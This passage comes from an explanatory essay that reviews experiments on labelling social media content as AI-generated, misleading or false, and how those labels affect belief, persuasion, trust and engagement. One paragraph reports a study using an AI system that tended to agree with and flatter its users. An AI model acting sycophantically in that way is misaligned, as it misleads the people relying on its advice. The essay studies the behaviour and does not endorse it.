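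| | The claim was true | The claim was false |
|---|---|---|
| **AI image** | People believed it less often | People believed it less often, and correctly rejected it 84.9% of the time instead of 82.1% |
| **Human-made image** | No reliable change | People believed it more often |

Labels made people less likely to believe false posts with AI images but more likely to believe false posts with ordinary photographs. These effects cancelled out, and people believed 28% of the false posts with or without labels. They believed 41% of the true posts with labels and 43% without. Many supporters hope labels will help people tell true from false, but labels made people slightly worse at it, lowering their score on the usual index from 0.47 to 0.41, where 0 means guessing.

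This result partly reflects the design. Half the AI images illustrated true claims, so the label carried no information about truth and participants did best to ignore it. Real feeds may be different, since Höltervennhoff and colleagues could not find enough true posts with AI images and rewrote the captions of false ones to make them true. If most realistic AI images attached to news claims do accompany false claims, people who distrust them will usually be right. That distrust will become less reliable if newspapers use more AI illustrations for accurate stories, and it does not help people recognize false captions on ordinary photographs.

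For *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang (2026) ran an experiment in China in which 433 people rated the credibility of eight posts about food safety and disease. GPT-4 wrote the posts in the style of the social network Weibo, four with correct science and four with misinformation. A red notice stating that the content "was detected as being generated by AI" appeared on posts at random. The notice lowered the credibility of correct posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. It raised the credibility of misinformation, and the reported coefficients seem to imply a rise of about 0.7 points.

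They suggest that Chinese readers tend to see AI as objective, which makes a false claim that sounds factual more credible, but also as cold, which makes a careful explanation less credible. Li and Yang (2024) give some support for the direction of the effect, having found that AI labels slightly raised both the perceived accuracy of misinformation and people's willingness to share it. The size of the effect is hard to accept, because a rise of 0.7 points would be larger than the effect of the word "False" in Altay and Gilardi's experiment, and in the opposite direction. It is also based on only four false posts. The safer conclusion is that people's reactions to an "AI-generated" label depend on what they already think of AI, so the same label could make one audience more suspicious and another more trusting.

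*It Works When It Works* reports experiments in which labels on political images convinced people that humans had been less involved in making the images, whether or not this was so. The labels did not change how true people thought the images were. A label meant only to describe how an image was made should not change that judgment.

### What happens to unlabelled content

A buyer who sees "made with AI" on one of two castle pictures may assume that a person made the other. On social media, labels on some items make people trust the unlabelled ones more, which researchers call the *implied authenticity effect*. This matters because platforms miss many fakes, and a fake can reach a large audience. The deepfakes in the audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues had a median of 160,000 views.

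*Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) tested whether labelling some AI images makes people more likely to believe unlabelled images. The study showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts each, six with genuine news photographs and six with AI images, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. One group saw the label "AI-generated" on three of the six AI images, a second saw "Misleading" on three, and a third saw no labels. Participants rated whether each event had really happened.

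The "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the labelled images by 0.27 standard deviations, and the "Misleading" label lowered it by 0.28. This experiment is a fairer test of the fifth premise than the first American experiment, because the labels looked alike and participants also judged genuine images. But the small print under "Misleading" also mentioned AI, so that label combined both messages. The experiment therefore shows that a "Misleading" heading added almost nothing to a notice about AI, but not how a label about harm alone would have affected belief.

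Belief in the unlabelled images rose by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth of the drop for the labelled ones. Most of the rise seems to have come from the genuine photographs, where believing more was correct. For unlabelled AI images the rise was about half as large and could have been chance, although the experiment was too small to show whether the two rises really differed.

In the German study, belief fell by 0.091 for labelled images and rose by 0.019 for unlabelled ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. By a rough calculation, if the same held on a real platform, labels would lower the average belief in AI fakes as long as the platform labelled more than about 17% of them. The platforms that Rijsbosch and colleagues audited labelled about a third of deepfakes. But the participants in the German study saw labels on half the AI images, and nobody knows how the effect changes when labels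 are rarer. The average also counts all fakes equally, although those that escape labelling are likely to be the ones whose makers tried hardest to deceive.

Other studies found less. Altay and Gilardi saw no reliable change in ratings of unlabelled headlines, and *It Works When It Works* found limited evidence of an effect. Höltervennhoff and colleagues reported the most worrying result, that people who saw AI labels became more willing to believe false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs. They suggest that people may treat a missing label as a sign that somebody has checked the claim, or may be so busy looking for AI that they overlook older kinds of deception.

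### Persuasion, trust and audience

A message can persuade without being false, so lawmakers may also hope that labels will make people more resistant to AI-written propaganda. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant read a message by OpenAI's GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an "expert AI model" had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it.

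The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a scale of 100. The AI label changed that by 0.11 points compared with no label, a difference too small for such an experiment to distinguish from zero. The label also did not change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. About 95% of those told that AI had written the message believed it, so the lack of effect was not because people missed the label. Older participants were the exception, as messages labeled as AI-written persuaded them about three points less than messages labeled as human-written.

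The label "expert AI model" is flattering, and few regulators would choose it. A plain "AI-generated" label might have had a larger effect. The researchers had also corrected factual errors in the messages and chosen topics that few people have strong views on. Readers persuaded by accurate arguments had no obvious reason to change their minds on learning their source, so the result need not mean that they reasoned badly.

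If the critics are right, a warning about how a system behaves should work better than a notice that it is AI. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested this on 2,610 people, using an AI system that tended to agree with its users and flatter them. A bare notice that the system was AI did not change people's opinions of it. Explicit warnings about sycophancy lowered people's trust in the system, their sense of its objectivity and their wish to return to it by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them.

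Research on real platforms has mainly measured whether labels shrink creators' audiences. *Made with AI* found that disclosure reduced engagement, both on TikTok after the platform introduced AI disclosures and in a series of experiments. For *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*, Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer (2026) ran two experiments in which they showed 696 people Instagram profiles with content labelled as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. According to Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, identical content drew less engagement when it was labelled as AI-generated. The fall was much smaller for "AI-enhanced", which fits Altay and Gilardi's finding that people react mainly to the idea of full automation.

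*LLM or Human?* (2026) cites research in which people rated AI-made advertisements above human-made ones, but by a smaller margin when the use of AI was disclosed. It also cites thirteen experiments in which people had less trust in individuals and organisations that disclosed using AI.

These losses are a problem for any rule that relies on creators to label their own work. Creators who label honestly lose viewers, while those who don't label keep them and may gain a little from the implied authenticity effect. If nobody checks, the first premise implies that fewer creators will label their work. The loss of viewers is also a poor measure of harm to the public, because people who prefer human work may be using the labels to find it.

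### Who decides that something misleads

The experiments on harm labels used images that fact-checkers had already found misleading. Platforms lack that advantage, because somebody has to find out what happened before a platform can call a post misleading. Wittenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they left open which posts a platform should label.

Fact-checking takes time. As a made-up example, if a platform received a million AI images a day and each fact-checker could settle eight cases a day, checking one image in a hundred would take 1,250 fact-checkers. A platform can save effort by checking only posts that are spreading fast, but many people will then see a post before its label appears.

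Sparse harm labels can also make people more likely to believe unlabelled content. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with fact-checkers' labels on headlines, in which belief in unlabelled headlines rose by about a third as much as it fell for labelled ones. By the same arithmetic as for AI images, those labels would do more good than harm only if fact-checkers reached over a quarter of false headlines, which seems unachievable on a large platform. This increase in belief is probably smaller when labels are rare, because people have to notice labels before they can draw conclusions from missing ones. Altay and Gilardi found no such increase for "False" labels on headlines.

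Disagreement over who should set the rules and what to label may be a harder problem than scale. Höltervennhoff and colleagues held focus groups with 18 people before their survey, and half of them worried that a platform or authority in charge of labels would abuse its power. Participants variously thought that governments, platforms, AI companies or users themselves should make and enforce the rules. Some first suggested labelling only contentious images but could not say which ones, and most ended up wanting a label on every AI image. They preferred a rule based on how an image was made partly because it leaves less room for opinion.

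This is a good argument against making governments or platforms rule on every political video. It is much weaker against harm labels in general, because many claims are not seriously in dispute. A photo of a flood captioned with the wrong country is misleading whatever the viewer's politics, and a label can name the checker and link to the original photo so that anyone can confirm the error. X already lets its users attach notes to misleading posts. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite an analysis of five years of these notes, 11% of which mentioned AI generation, so people who judge whether a post misleads sometimes also use its origin as evidence.

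Process labels need judgement too. Somebody has to decide how much AI editing deserves a label, and EU law defines a "deep fake" partly by what viewers would wrongly believe. Mistakes are a serious problem for either kind of label. One focus group member said of wrong labels, "if it even happens once then no trust", and most survey participants thought that even occasional mistakes would make people lose trust. Still, about three quarters of the survey participants who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms.

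### Which words for which purpose

A platform that wants to tell people how something was made should use "AI-generated" for content that AI made, and describe smaller uses in a few words. A label such as "AI polished our reporter's text" would probably do an honest newspaper little harm, judging by Altay and Gilardi's second experiment. Meta instead replaced "Made with AI" with the vaguer "AI Info" after users complained that their pictures had been wrongly flagged. The new label no longer implies that AI made the picture, but it leaves viewers unsure whether AI invented the scene or removed some grain. Gong, Cui and colleagues (2026) suggest that ambiguous labels may also put people off the content.

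Once someone has shown that a claim is untrue, "False" with a link to the evidence is a better label than "AI-generated". In the headline experiment, it lowered ratings more than three times as much as an AI label did. It also works for an old photograph with a new caption, which would be wrongly labeled as "AI-generated".

Realistic AI pictures of news events are harder to label before anyone has checked them. The label "AI-generated" is accurate, software can add it immediately, and it lowered belief about as much as a general warning did. Adding "could mislead people" lowered belief further in the American experiment, but the researchers tested that wording only on fakes. It would be unfounded on an AI illustration of a true story.

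Labeling a fake "AI-generated" will not do much to stop people from sharing it. The labels "Manipulated" and "False" worked somewhat better, and Wittenberg and colleagues suggest that platforms combine labels with stronger measures, such as removing posts or showing them to fewer people. None of the wordings did much to reduce the effect of a persuasive message or a flattering chatbot, so a government worried about those would have to regulate the messages or the chatbots directly.
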